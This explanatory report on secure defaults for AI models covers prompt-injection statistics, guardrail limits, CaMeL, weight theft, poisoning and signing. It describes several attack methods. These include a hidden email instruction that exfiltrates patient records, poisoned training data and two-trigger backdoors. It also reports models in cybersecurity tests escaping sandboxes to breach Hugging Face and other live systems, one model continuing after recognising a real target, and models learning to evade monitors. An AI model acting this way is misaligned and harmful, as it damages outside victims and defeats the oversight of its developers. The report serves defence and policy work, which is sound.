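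The figures come from different tests, so they can't be ranked against each other. Anthropic and OpenAI published results for their own products, though Gray Swan ran the benchmark in Anthropic's card. PromptArmor has a reason to show that agents are vulnerable, and it promotes its test as the one with the highest success rates against leading models. Shade practises on the same scenarios it later attacks, which few real criminals could do. Anthropic points out that a real attacker doesn't know the target's set-up and risks being caught each time an attack fails.

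Results for a single model can differ just as much. The Decoder reported in July that, after 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0 per cent of cases on Gray Swan's benchmark. In September, on a version with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, the figure was 4.8 per cent. Attackers succeeded 10.0 per cent of the time in PromptArmor's test, and in none of the 129 scenarios in Anthropic's own test of browser agents, though 129 scenarios are too few to rule out a true success rate of about 2 per cent. If a standard had set a pass mark of 3 per cent on Gray Swan's benchmark, Opus 5 would have passed in July and failed in September.

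Newer models aren't always more resistant. Without extra safeguards, Shade succeeded at least once in 7 of the 40 scenarios against Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 31 against the later Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test.

### Why the number of attempts matters

A success rate of 1 per cent sounds low, but sending an email costs almost nothing. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

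1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who sends the hospital 100 different emails will probably get through, since 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63. At GPT-6 Sol's rate of 2.87 per cent, 24 attempts give an even chance of at least one success. At 0.1 per cent, an even chance takes nearly 700 attempts, which is a real improvement but still few for an attacker who can automate them.

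Real attempts aren't independent. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, when the model operated a computer through the graphical interface, succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time on the first attempt and 78.6 per cent by the 200th. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have passed 99 per cent by the 25th. The Shade results show the same pattern. With filters on, 0.39 per cent of attempts against Claude Opus 5 succeeded. At that rate, 200 independent attempts on each of the 40 scenarios would have broken about 22 of them, but the actual attempts broke 11.

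Successful attacks therefore cluster in some scenarios, where they work repeatedly, while in others all 200 attempts fail. The average success rate doesn't show this difference. A hospital whose assistant resembles one of the weak scenarios faces a much higher risk than the published rate suggests, and can learn this only by testing its own assistant.

The clustering is worse for customers as a group. Anthropic notes that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that summarises it. Sending that email to a thousand hospitals with the same assistant is closer to one trial than to a thousand independent trials, so it works at nearly all of them or almost none.

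David C expects that attackers will have to refine their attacks through repeated attempts on a live system, so an organisation that records failed tool calls may notice an attack before it succeeds.

### NIST's proof about guardrails

In June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof that no fixed set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Vassilev, a senior scientist at the agency, presented the proof in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) and published it in the journal *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026. The proof adapts the incompleteness theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that a finite set of mathematical rules can't prove every true mathematical statement.

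The proof concerns a policy, which forbids some prompts, and a checker C, a program that enforces the policy. Given a statement T and a proposed proof p, the checker returns 1 only if T is true and p is a proof of it that the checker can verify. The main theorem is that for any checker there is a true statement T about the forbidden prompts such that

C(T, p) ≠ 1 for every p

In other words, the checker will never confirm T, whatever proof it examines. Vassilev follows a version of Gödel's argument that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin published in 1974:

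1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can lengthen one by adding a harmless sentence about the weather.
2. Choose a large number n. Only finitely many programs are n bits long or shorter, and each outputs at most one prompt. So for infinitely many forbidden prompts x, it is true that "every algorithm that outputs x" is longer than n. This is the statement T.
3. Now write a program that goes through every forbidden prompt and every possible proof until the checker confirms T for some x, and then outputs that x.
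4. This program is short. Apart from a fixed part, it only has to store the number n, and storing a million takes about 20 bits.
5. If the checker ever confirmed T, this short program would output a prompt that no short program can output. That is impossible, so the checker never confirms T.

The argument assumes prompts of any length, unlimited computing power and a checker that never accepts a false proof. A second theorem covers real models, which can take in only a limited amount of text at once.

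The theorem alone doesn't establish that some harmful prompt will get past every set of guardrails. T is a statement about the length of computer programs, not about whether a prompt is harmful, and a filter can work without determining how short a program could produce the text it checks. If a policy forbids every prompt that contains the word "bomb", a simple program can enforce it perfectly, even though T remains unprovable for that policy too. A filter that blocks everything is also impossible to evade, though it would be impractical.

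That conclusion also depends on a premise about language, which Vassilev argues for separately. A request for how to break bank encryption could come from a historian, a cryptography student or a thief, and the wording may not show which. Since people can rephrase a request in endless ways, a finite list of rules will miss some versions. This argument is plausible and fits the test results, but it rests on examples.

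For real models the obstacle is practical. Only finitely many prompts fit into a model, so someone could in principle list every forbidden one, but nobody can test more than a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. Lower-case letters and spaces alone can form about 10^143 different messages of 100 characters.

The argument supports dropping any requirement in standards that a model be immune to attack. ETSI's rule that AI systems "withstand adversarial AI attacks" needs to specify at least a set of attacks, a number of attempts and a date. NIST recommends that organisations keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails after each discovery, and plan to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. An auditor could check all of this, for example by asking how many days passed between the discovery of an attack and the update that blocked it. Vassilev aims to make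 finding a new attack take more resources than attackers have. Defenders can make progress toward that goal without proving that a model is secure.

The proof doesn't show how often attacks succeed or how to find a successful one. It also gives no reason to doubt simple limits on what the assistant can do, although Vassilev's wording seems to include them. He counts access rules and approval steps among the guardrails. If the assistant's account has no permission to open test results, no wording in an email will give it that permission. The database refuses the request without checking whether the email was hostile.

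### Putting the boundary outside the model

Zhou and colleagues distinguish empirical defences, whose guarantee rests on test results, from structural defences, whose guarantee follows from how the system is built. Training and filters are empirical. The best-known structural design for agents is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

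CaMeL uses two models and an ordinary program called an interpreter. Suppose the hospital instructs its assistant to answer people who ask when their appointment is.

**The plan.** The first model, the planner, reads the hospital's instruction and nothing else. Before anyone opens an email, it writes a short program along these lines:

```
email   = next_message()
patient = extract(email, "name and date of birth")
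visit   = find_appointment(patient)
send(to = email.sender, text = visit)
```

The interpreter runs the program line by line. When it fetches the email, it labels the contents as coming from outside the hospital.

The second model, which has no tools, reads the email and fills in a name and a date of birth. Suppose the email contains a hidden instruction to look up a patient's test results and send them to the email's author. The instruction may well fool this model, but the model can only return the two fields, and the program has no code that opens test results.

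The attacker can still corrupt the data used to look up the appointment. The hidden text might make the second model return the name of another patient, such as a celebrity. The interpreter then finds the celebrity's appointment and labels it as visible only to the hospital's staff and the celebrity. CaMeL calls such labels capabilities.

Before running the last line, which sends the reply, the interpreter compares the label with the recipient. The sender's address isn't the one on file for the celebrity, so the interpreter blocks the message or refers it to a member of staff.

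Neither model has to detect the attack, because the planner never receives the hostile text and the model that processes it can't act. The hospital's security depends on the interpreter and its rules about who may see what, which an auditor can read and test.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks with its guarantees in place, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended system. The hospital's assistant would therefore fail to finish about one in twelve of the tasks it could otherwise complete. CaMeL also typically used nearly three times as many tokens, so each reply would cost more.

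The average loss is modest, but it falls on tasks whose steps can't be planned in advance. The planner has to set the steps before the assistant reads the email. It can plan for "tell people when their appointment is" but not for "do whatever this email asks", because the tools needed for the second task depend on what the email says. Many buyers want an open-ended assistant, which is the hardest kind to protect in this way.

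CaMeL also doesn't ensure that the text passing through it is true. If the hospital asks for a summary of an email, hidden text in the email can make the summary misleading, and a nurse who believes it may personally do what the attacker wanted. The rules can also allow mistakes. If a patient's file contains an old address that now belongs to someone else, the interpreter will send the appointment there.

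*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster et al., 2026) extends the approach to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. These agents are harder to protect because they normally choose each click after seeing the result of the last one. In the paper's design, the planner instead writes out the whole task in advance, with branches for the different screens that might appear. The agent kept at most 57 per cent of the performance of leading models on a standard benchmark. An attacker could still alter the screen to steer the agent down the wrong branch, so the design needed further protections.

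Simpler designs give up more flexibility. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, recommends a 2025 paper on design patterns by 11 researchers from organisations including IBM, Google and Microsoft. Its main principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with serious consequences. David C passes on a rule of thumb from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model processes text from someone, it should have no more privileges than that person. Under this rule, the hospital's assistant could tell a stranger the visiting hours, but could open a record only after ordinary software confirmed that the writer was the patient.

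None of these designs is a property of the model weights. A developer that sells only a model can lower the rate at which attacks succeed, but it can't decide which of the hospital's records a given person may see. The supplier of the whole assistant could deliver the interpreter switched on and have it refuse every message containing patient data until the hospital has written its rules. That would satisfy two parts of the four-part test, protection as delivered and refusal when something fails, even if the model were as easy to fool as any on the market.

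## Secure defaults for those who build models

Researchers inside an AI company, much like the hospital, mostly use what they are given as it comes. They ask colleagues for a copy of the weights, a batch of training data or a sealed computer for testing. The four-part test for secure defaults can therefore apply to what a developer gives its own staff.

| | Protected from the start | Weakening is deliberate and informed | Fails by refusing |
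|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Nobody can copy the file until someone grants access | Two people approve each copy | If the permission check is down, nobody gets a copy |
| Training data | New data stays out until someone records its source | A named person accepts the risk of an unrecorded source | Data with a broken record stays out |
| Outside components | Software loads only files with a valid signature | A named person approves each unsigned file | A file that fails the check doesn't load |
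| Test environments | Internet access off, monitoring on | Someone opens a connection for one test and records why | If the monitor stops, the test stops |

The remaining condition, no extra charge, also matters inside a company. Some research teams will go without monitoring if it comes out of their own computing budget, or without a sealed machine if they have to wait two weeks for one.

### Weights

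How well a developer needs to protect its weights depends on who wants to steal them. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, defined five security levels, each matched to a type of attacker. A developer reaches a level if it could probably stop that type of attacker.

| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
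| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal gang or a dishonest employee | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's hackers on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

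Many of RAND's recommendations are about defaults, such as keeping few copies of the weights and giving few people access to them. The highest security level, level 5, would also require completely isolated networks, special hardware that runs a model without releasing its weights, and physical limits on how fast data can leave the building. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could reach level 5 yet, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

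A speed limit on outgoing data works because a model's weights are much larger than its answers. A model with 520 billion weights, at two bytes each, fills about 1.04 terabytes. Over a line that carries one megabyte per second, a thief would need 12 days to send the file out, but the same line could carry roughly 250,000 tokens of answers every second. The thief could send the file faster by compressing it, so the limit mainly gives the developer time to notice.

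It is hard to tell which RAND level the leading developers meet. OpenAI and Anthropic both described new protections for weights in August 2026, but neither gave a level. Anthropic had been more specific in May 2025, when it said its protections should stop criminal groups and most insiders, but not sophisticated insiders or states that target the company specifically. That is roughly level 3, except that it doesn't cover sophisticated insiders. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework uses RAND's levels, recommending about level 2 for a model that could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction and level 4 for one that could automate AI research. These recommendations are for the industry and don't show which level Google meets. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe the adoption of RAND's measures as incomplete.

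### Training data

Banerjee and Aarne argue that developers and governments pay too little attention to tampering compared with theft, and point out that nobody has written an equivalent of RAND's levels for tampering. They cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to put a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. The main backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, so a subtler one might take more documents.

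A developer has little chance of finding 250 poisoned documents by spot checks. If its staff read 100,000 documents chosen at random from a billion, they would have about a 2.5 per cent chance of seeing even one of the poisoned ones.

The developer can also keep a provenance record for each document, listing where it came from, when it arrived, its hash and which models trained on it. Suppose the developer later learns that a stranger bought a lapsed medical website in March and filled it with new pages. It can use good records to find every page it downloaded from that site after March and every model trained on one, when it might otherwise not know whether it had used any of them.

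The records don't detect poisoned data, which can come from a respectable source. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and how that text let users get around the model's restrictions. Testing the finished model may not reveal the problem, because an attacker can build a backdoor that activates only when two triggers appear together. If one trigger is the name of a particular hospital, the developer's tests will probably never activate the backdoor.

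### Outside components and signed files

ETSI's standard already requires developers to release a hash, which shows whether a file has changed but not who published the hash. A digital signature identifies the publisher using a pair of keys. The developer signs with a private key it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

Suppose the hospital's supplier builds its assistant on a model that another company publishes for download. Signing would work like this:

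1. The developer lists the hash of every file in the release, adds the model's name and version, and signs the list.
2. The supplier gets the developer's public key separately, for example with the contract.
3. Before loading the model, the supplier's software checks the signature on the list, computes the hash of each downloaded file and compares it with the list.
4. If either check fails, the software refuses to load the model and alerts someone.

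Suppose an attacker breaks into the download site and swaps one of the files. The new file's hash won't match the one in the developer's signed list, so the supplier's software rejects it. If the attacker also changes the list, its signature is no longer valid. The attacker could still offer an older release that has a known weakness and a genuine signature, so the software should also check the version number. These checks fail if the attacker steals the private key, so the developer should keep it off ordinary machines.

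Signatures also help against impostors. According to Daily Security Review's *Fake OpenAI Repo Trended on Hugging Face Before Malware Found*, a counterfeit OpenAI project became popular enough for Hugging Face's algorithm to promote it. An impostor can publish accurate hashes of its malicious files, but it can't sign them with OpenAI's key. Signatures would protect users only if OpenAI signed its releases and users' software checked signatures by default.

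Like a matching hash, a valid signature can't reveal poisoned training data, because the poisoning affects the weights before the developer signs them. A developer that unknowingly trained on the medical website would sign the backdoored weights, and the supplier's software would accept them. If the developer also signed and shared its provenance records, the supplier could at least find out later that its model had been trained on the site.

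### Tests that reached real systems

Before releasing a model, developers test how well it can attack software. They run these tests in sandboxes, which are isolated computers meant to keep the model from affecting anything outside. They usually switch off the safeguards that customers get, since a model that refuses to try would look harmless. In 2026, several models reached real systems during such tests.

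The best-known case came in July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's own systems. Banerjee and Aarne list misaligned AI agents among the actors who might tamper with a model, and this incident makes that threat look less speculative. The hospital's supplier might well download its model from Hugging Face, and a signature from the original developer would let it check the file without trusting the breached site.

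Anthropic then searched its own records and found three cases, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In the most serious one, a model got into a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. Anthropic later found a fourth case that its first search had missed. All four happened in test environments built by the same outside partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

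| Case | Open or switched off at the start | First known activity | Developer recognised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Customer safeguards off; no monitoring of the models' written reasoning | 12 May inside OpenAI; 10 July at Hugging Face | 19 July |
| Anthropic, first three | Internet access on by mistake; customer safeguards off on purpose | April for the earliest | 24 July |
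| Anthropic, fourth | Internet access on; customer safeguards off | January | August |

Detection therefore took between about a week and seven months, depending on the case and when one starts counting. OpenAI had earlier chances to detect the problem. One of its teams saw unauthorised internet access in late May, and a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the test could continue. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own alarm led it to investigate. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything.

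These settings fail the four-part test in different ways. Neither Anthropic nor its partner had decided to give the models internet access, and the instructions said the models had none. The UK AI Security Institute, by contrast, deliberately turned on internet access in a test of Claude Mythos 5, which then took unauthorised actions online. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that the institute found no resulting harm. Enabling access deliberately is better than enabling it by accident, but whoever does so still needs a way to stop the test.

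A model's own judgement was not a dependable safeguard. One of Anthropic's research models stopped when it recognised that its target was real, but Claude Opus 4.7 recognised this in all four of its runs and carried on.

Other cases have emerged since. Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios. Gulf News' *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach ‘obviously unacceptable’* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model breached an Australian health website in June during training exercises. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained in September that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

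### Whether basic precautions would have been enough

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, thinks ordinary good practice would probably have prevented these breaches. In *EFF’s AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework*, McKinney and Python (2026) blame companies for skipping basic precautions and for monitoring tests so poorly that they discovered most of the incidents long afterwards. Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly (2026) make a similar argument about Hugging Face in *EFF to Lawmakers*, where they say stronger sandboxes and monitoring were missing. They want new laws to close gaps in existing ones and focus on risks that have already caused harm.

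The EFF is almost certainly right about Anthropic's cases. Someone could have checked before each test whether the machine could reach the internet, and Anthropic lists that check among the measures that could have prevented the incidents. The company admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence.

The EFF's argument is weaker for prevention at OpenAI, which had tested its sandbox and believed it was sealed. A routine check of the settings might have found nothing wrong. But OpenAI's evidence supports the EFF on detection. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate relies on a monitor OpenAI improved with hindsight, so the real warning might have come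 later. Still, OpenAI already monitored many of its training runs this way and had not extended the practice to these tests.

Both companies have since changed their defaults. Anthropic now expects outside testers to run hacking tests with no internet access unless the test needs it, and to verify the setting every time. It is also building controls to stop its employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protection, which is close to the third condition of the four-part test. At OpenAI, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This reverses the default on 27 June, when the test continued unless someone decided to stop it.

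### The ten practices of October 2026

In October, three American agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, published voluntary advice on incidents of this kind, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). NIST contributed through CAISSI, its centre for testing advanced models. The advice is aimed especially at unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards, according to *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026).

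| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls; 2. Get the organisation and its staff ready to respond |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity; 4. Validate the monitors and secure them |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence; 6. Limit and shut down the activity |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before restarting |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties; 9. Notify the government; 10. Share information publicly |

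The first practice contains several secure defaults. Developers should give an agent only the access its task needs and, where possible, restrict its network access to a list of approved destinations. This follows Saltzer and Schroeder's rule that access should be based on permission rather than exclusion. The agencies also tell developers to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses and mistakes in the set-up, so a single layer of defence is hard to justify.

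An outsider could check some of this, such as whether a list of approved destinations exists. Other parts are too loose to check. "Where possible" lets the developer decide what is possible, and the agencies have put off setting a common way to score the severity of incidents. The advice is also narrower than it may seem, because it defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker instructed. If a stranger's email tricks the hospital's assistant into sending out test results, that doesn't count as a control incident, because the agencies treat a prompt injection as an instruction.

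Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the advice leaves victims dangerously exposed. The agencies' eighth practice does concern affected parties, and the second includes a channel for outsiders to report incidents. But victims can't report a breach they haven't noticed. They depend on the developer to find it and tell them, and voluntary advice gives them no right to be told. Anthropic notified the affected organisations three days after it identified its first three cases, which was quick, but the earliest activity was by then about three months old.

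Victims also have work to do that the developer can't do for them. SANS, a security training organisation, asks companies whether their response plans cover a breach caused by a supplier's internal test, including whom to call and what they owe their own customers. It also asks whether they could prove that nobody had tampered with their files, or only say that they had found no evidence of tampering. Signed files would help them prove it. In November NIST listed clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work. Hugging Face was none of these in OpenAI's test, so that list could leave out victims, who have the strongest complaint.

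### What it costs developers

Developers can reasonably argue that strict defaults slow research. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and Anthropic for several weeks. OpenAI also delayed its Astra model and reported significant cost and delays to its research. Anthropic's wider security effort, which began in April, moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new features. If each engineer cost $500,000 a year and the move lasted three months (both figures are guesses), their time alone cost nearly $19 million.

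Some of the conflict arises because safeguards limit what a test can measure. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal set-up and instructions. That is a good reason to give customers the normal set-up, but testing with it would reveal much less about what the model could do for someone who had removed it. Realistic tests may need internet access for similar reasons. Monitoring can also cause problems in training, because a model may learn to evade a monitor that penalises it. Anthropic had to modify its monitor to avoid encouraging this.

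These are good reasons to switch off a model's refusals during a test, but they don't excuse leaving the network open by accident or the monitor off. A monitor that only watches, and stops the test if something goes wrong, doesn't hide what the model can do before then. Much of the expense also came from rebuilding systems that were already in use. Checking a connection before a test costs very little compared with stopping training for weeks. When developers skip the check, part of the loss falls on outsiders who had no say in the decision.

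Competition is a harder objection to answer, because a developer that pauses while its rivals keep training may lose ground, possibly to less careful companies. Anthropic wants the industry to adopt a lawful, verifiable way to slow down together. A much more modest shared rule would require every hacking test to start with the network closed and a monitor running. This would put the same small burden on every developer that followed it.

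## Secure defaults for those who deploy models

A hospital could buy an assistant built on a signed, carefully tested model and still connect it to every patient record through an administrator's account. The harm a stranger's email could do would then depend less on the model than on about a dozen settings around it, and many customers never change the defaults.

In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and Britain tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, that rules out a hospital assistant that opens patient records. But the agencies also recommend starting with little access and adding more in stages. A supplier could follow both pieces of advice by delivering an assistant that answers general questions and can't reach any records.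 The hospital would then depart from the advice only if it chose to turn on access to them.

### The assistant as delivered

Suppose one company (the supplier) sells the assistant, another developed the model, and a cloud host runs it. The table compares a weak and a secure version of the assistant.

| Setting | Weak default | Secure default | Who sets it | What it costs | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
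| Staff login | One shared password | Individual accounts with multi-factor authentication | Supplier requires it; hospital connects its accounts | A few days of IT work | Try to log in with only a password |
| Assistant's identity | A nurse's or administrator's account, with a key that never expires | Its own account, with credentials that expire within an hour | Hospital creates the account; supplier supports short-lived credentials | Set-up time, and an outage if renewal fails | Look for the assistant's name in the records system's log; try yesterday's credential |
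| Tools | All on | Each one off until an administrator enables it | Supplier | A slower start | List the active tools on a fresh installation |
| Reading and writing | Can read and change every record | Reads named types of record; writing needs a separate decision | Supplier ships it read-only; hospital names the records | Staff make changes by hand at first | Use the assistant's account to try to change a record |
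| Outbound connections | Any internet address | Approved destinations only | Hospital's network team or the host | Keeping the list up to date | Request an unlisted site from the assistant's server |
| Approval | None | A person approves harmful actions that nobody can undo | Supplier enforces it; hospital chooses the actions | About 17 minutes of staff time a day | Trigger such an action and see if it waits |
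| Retention | Host keeps prompts indefinitely | Host deletes them after a short, fixed period | Host, under the contract | Less evidence when something goes wrong | Read the contract and ask for an audit report |
| Reuse for training | On unless the customer objects | Off unless the customer agrees | Developer | The developer gets less data | Check the setting and the contract |
| Logging | Off, or only in the premium plan | On, included in the price, and out of the assistant's reach | Supplier | Storage | Send a test message, find its entry, and try to delete it with the assistant's account |
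| Spending | No limit | Limits per email and per day | Host enforces them; hospital picks the figures | Some genuine work may stop on a busy day | Set a low limit and exceed it |
| Updates | New models and tools arrive unannounced | Security fixes install themselves; new models and tools wait for the hospital's tests | Developer and supplier | A round of tests for each change | Compare the current version and tool list with the approved ones |
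| Off switch | Call the supplier | One control stops the assistant and cancels its credentials | Supplier builds it; hospital holds it | Staff must answer email by hand | Use it in a drill and time it |

The *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, Britain's official guide to its code, written by Sotiropoulos, includes a hospital chatbot among its scenarios but deliberately leaves out how to verify conformity. Ten of the twelve checks in the table need only a test account and an afternoon or two. The other two cover retention and training, which happen on someone else's computers. For example, according to OpenAI's *App security whitepaper*, the company does not by default train on data that apps retrieve in Enterprise workspaces. The hospital can confirm that promise in its contract but can't inspect the training data.

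An assistant running under a nurse's account could open everything the nurse can. ASD's ACSC recommends checking permission at every request, even when the assistant has its own account, because an agent that checks only at startup may keep using access that the hospital has since withdrawn.

Logging can compromise privacy, because a log that stores whole prompts becomes a second copy of the patient records. The hospital can record which email arrived, which record the assistant opened and where the reply went, and leave out the medical content. ASD's ACSC adds that agents should have no write access to logs and that a person should review any request to delete them. Few products seem to meet this standard. Metere compared the security framework enclawed with eleven other AI projects and found no tamper-evident log in any of the others' public documentation. However, Metere wrote enclawed,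 and several of the eleven are components that weren't designed to keep such a log.

A spending limit can backfire if it covers only the whole day. Suppose the assistant handles 2,000 emails a day at 5,000 tokens each and $10 per million tokens, which comes to $100. An attacker sends 200 of those emails, with hidden puzzles that make the model use 46 times as many tokens. The bill rises to $550:

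(1,800 × 5,000 + 200 × 5,000 × 46) × $10 / 1,000,000 = $550

A daily limit of $200 would save the hospital $350, but the assistant would stop partway through the day and real patients would get no answer. A limit of 20,000 tokens per email would hold the bill to $130 and keep the assistant running.

### One email, two configurations

In the earlier example, an email about visiting hours hides a request for a named patient's test results. The model obeys the request in both configurations, because no current model reliably ignores such hidden text.

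| Step | Weak configuration | Secure configuration | Setting that matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The software passes the email to the model | The model reads the hidden instruction | The same | None |
| 2. The model requests the test results | The records system recognises an administrator and opens them | The records system refuses, because the assistant's account covers only appointments and contact details | Identity; reading and writing |
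| 3. The model addresses a reply with the results to the stranger | The reply goes out at once | The reply waits for a person, because it contains patient data and the address isn't on file | Approval |
| 4. The model tries to load a web page whose address contains the results | The request leaves the hospital | The network blocks the unlisted site | Outbound connections |
| 5. The model repeats the attack for 500 patients | It continues all night | It stops at the limit for one email | Spending |
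| 6. The hospital investigates | The log, if there is one, shows an administrator opening records | The log links each request to the email that led to it | Identity; logging |
| 7. The hospital stops the assistant | The supplier's help desk opens on Monday | The duty manager cancels its credentials within a minute | Off switch |

In the secure configuration, the attack ends at step 2. The later steps matter if the hospital has loosened a default setting, for example because a clinic asked for the assistant to answer questions about test results. The records system would then open the file, and the hospital would depend on approval and the network block to stop the attack.

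An attacker can also use hidden text to request something the assistant is permitted to do, such as look up a celebrity's next appointment. If the appointment is at a cancer clinic, disclosing it could suggest that the celebrity has cancer. Step 3 is the first real obstacle to this attack. Read-only access would block a request to cancel the appointment. ASD's ACSC gives the example of a phishing email that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware. The secure assistant would have no tool for downloading files and no route to the attacker's site.

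None of these settings prevents a misleading summary, and the approval step fails if the person at the screen clicks "approve" without reading.

### How much approval people can do

Suppose the assistant makes six tool calls for each of the day's 2,000 emails: it fetches the email, identifies the patient, checks the address on file, looks up the appointment, saves a draft and sends the reply. If staff must approve every call and take ten seconds each time, the hospital needs

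2,000 × 6 × 10 seconds = 120,000 seconds ≈ 33 hours a day

That is full-time work for about four people, who could probably have answered many of the emails themselves.

Most of those calls only read something or save a draft. Nobody can take back a sent email, but a standard reply about visiting hours does no harm, and appointment details sent to the address on file go to the right person as long as the file is correct. The hospital could let ordinary software release both kinds of message. It would keep approval for irreversible actions that could hurt someone, such as sending patient data anywhere else or giving away an appointment slot. If 5 per cent of emails lead to one such action each, the burden falls to

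2,000 × 0.05 × 10 seconds = 1,000 seconds ≈ 17 minutes a day

The narrow rule also leaves reviewers time to read each request carefully. At one minute per approval, it takes 1 hour 40 minutes a day, while approving every call would take 200 hours.

The best measurements of how carefully people read approval requests come from programmers. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are harmless, so the high approval rate alone isn't proof of carelessness. Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after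 50 or more prompts.

If four hospital staff had to approve 12,000 calls a day, each would see about 3,000 approval prompts, and nearly all of those would come after the fiftieth. If two people split 100 approvals evenly, neither would see more than 50.

These results may not carry over to a hospital. The testers worked in a practice environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, and a dangerous computer command can be harder to recognise than a message to the wrong person. Anthropic also had a reason to publish figures that showed people doing badly at manual approval, because it was explaining why it had replaced that approval with an automatic check. Even so, staff would have to do several times better than the testers before a hospital could rely on approval alone.

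The automatic check, a classifier that reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89 per cent). The testers caught only six that it missed. Using both would have stopped 943 and let 110 dangerous commands through. A second reviewer of either kind is no substitute for an account that can't open test results.

Approval requests might work better if they described the proposed action clearly. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. They may reject many plans for being poor rather than dangerous, but a plan at least gives them something to judge. Similarly, a nurse can judge "Send this patient's blood results to an address that isn't in the file?" more easily than "Allow tool call send_message?" ASD's ACSC adds that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval.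 Otherwise, a hidden instruction could cause the model to skip approval for its next action.

### What leading products ship

Coding agents, which run commands on a programmer's computer, are the products with the most detailed public documentation. They face another form of the hospital's problem because they read files and web pages that strangers wrote.

According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the company's coding agent, Codex, starts with network access off and can change files only in the current project. It asks the user before going beyond either limit. Its web search uses stored copies of pages by default, which reduces its exposure to malicious instructions recently added to pages. Codex exports activity logs only if the customer turns this on, and the logs omit the text of users' prompts unless the customer chooses to include it.

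Claude Code used to ask for permission before running any command or changing any file. On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made an automatic check by a classifier the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Enterprise customers are due to get notice before their default changes. The change may have weakened the default, because people no longer see each action, but by Anthropic's figures they were stopping very few of the dangerous ones. In an outside evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models with the check on. However, the evaluators had tuned those attacks against an older Claude model, and in a separate exercise with the safety company Apollo Research the classifier still missed 7 per cent of attacks after improvements. Anthropic recommends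 that people continue to review high-stakes changes.

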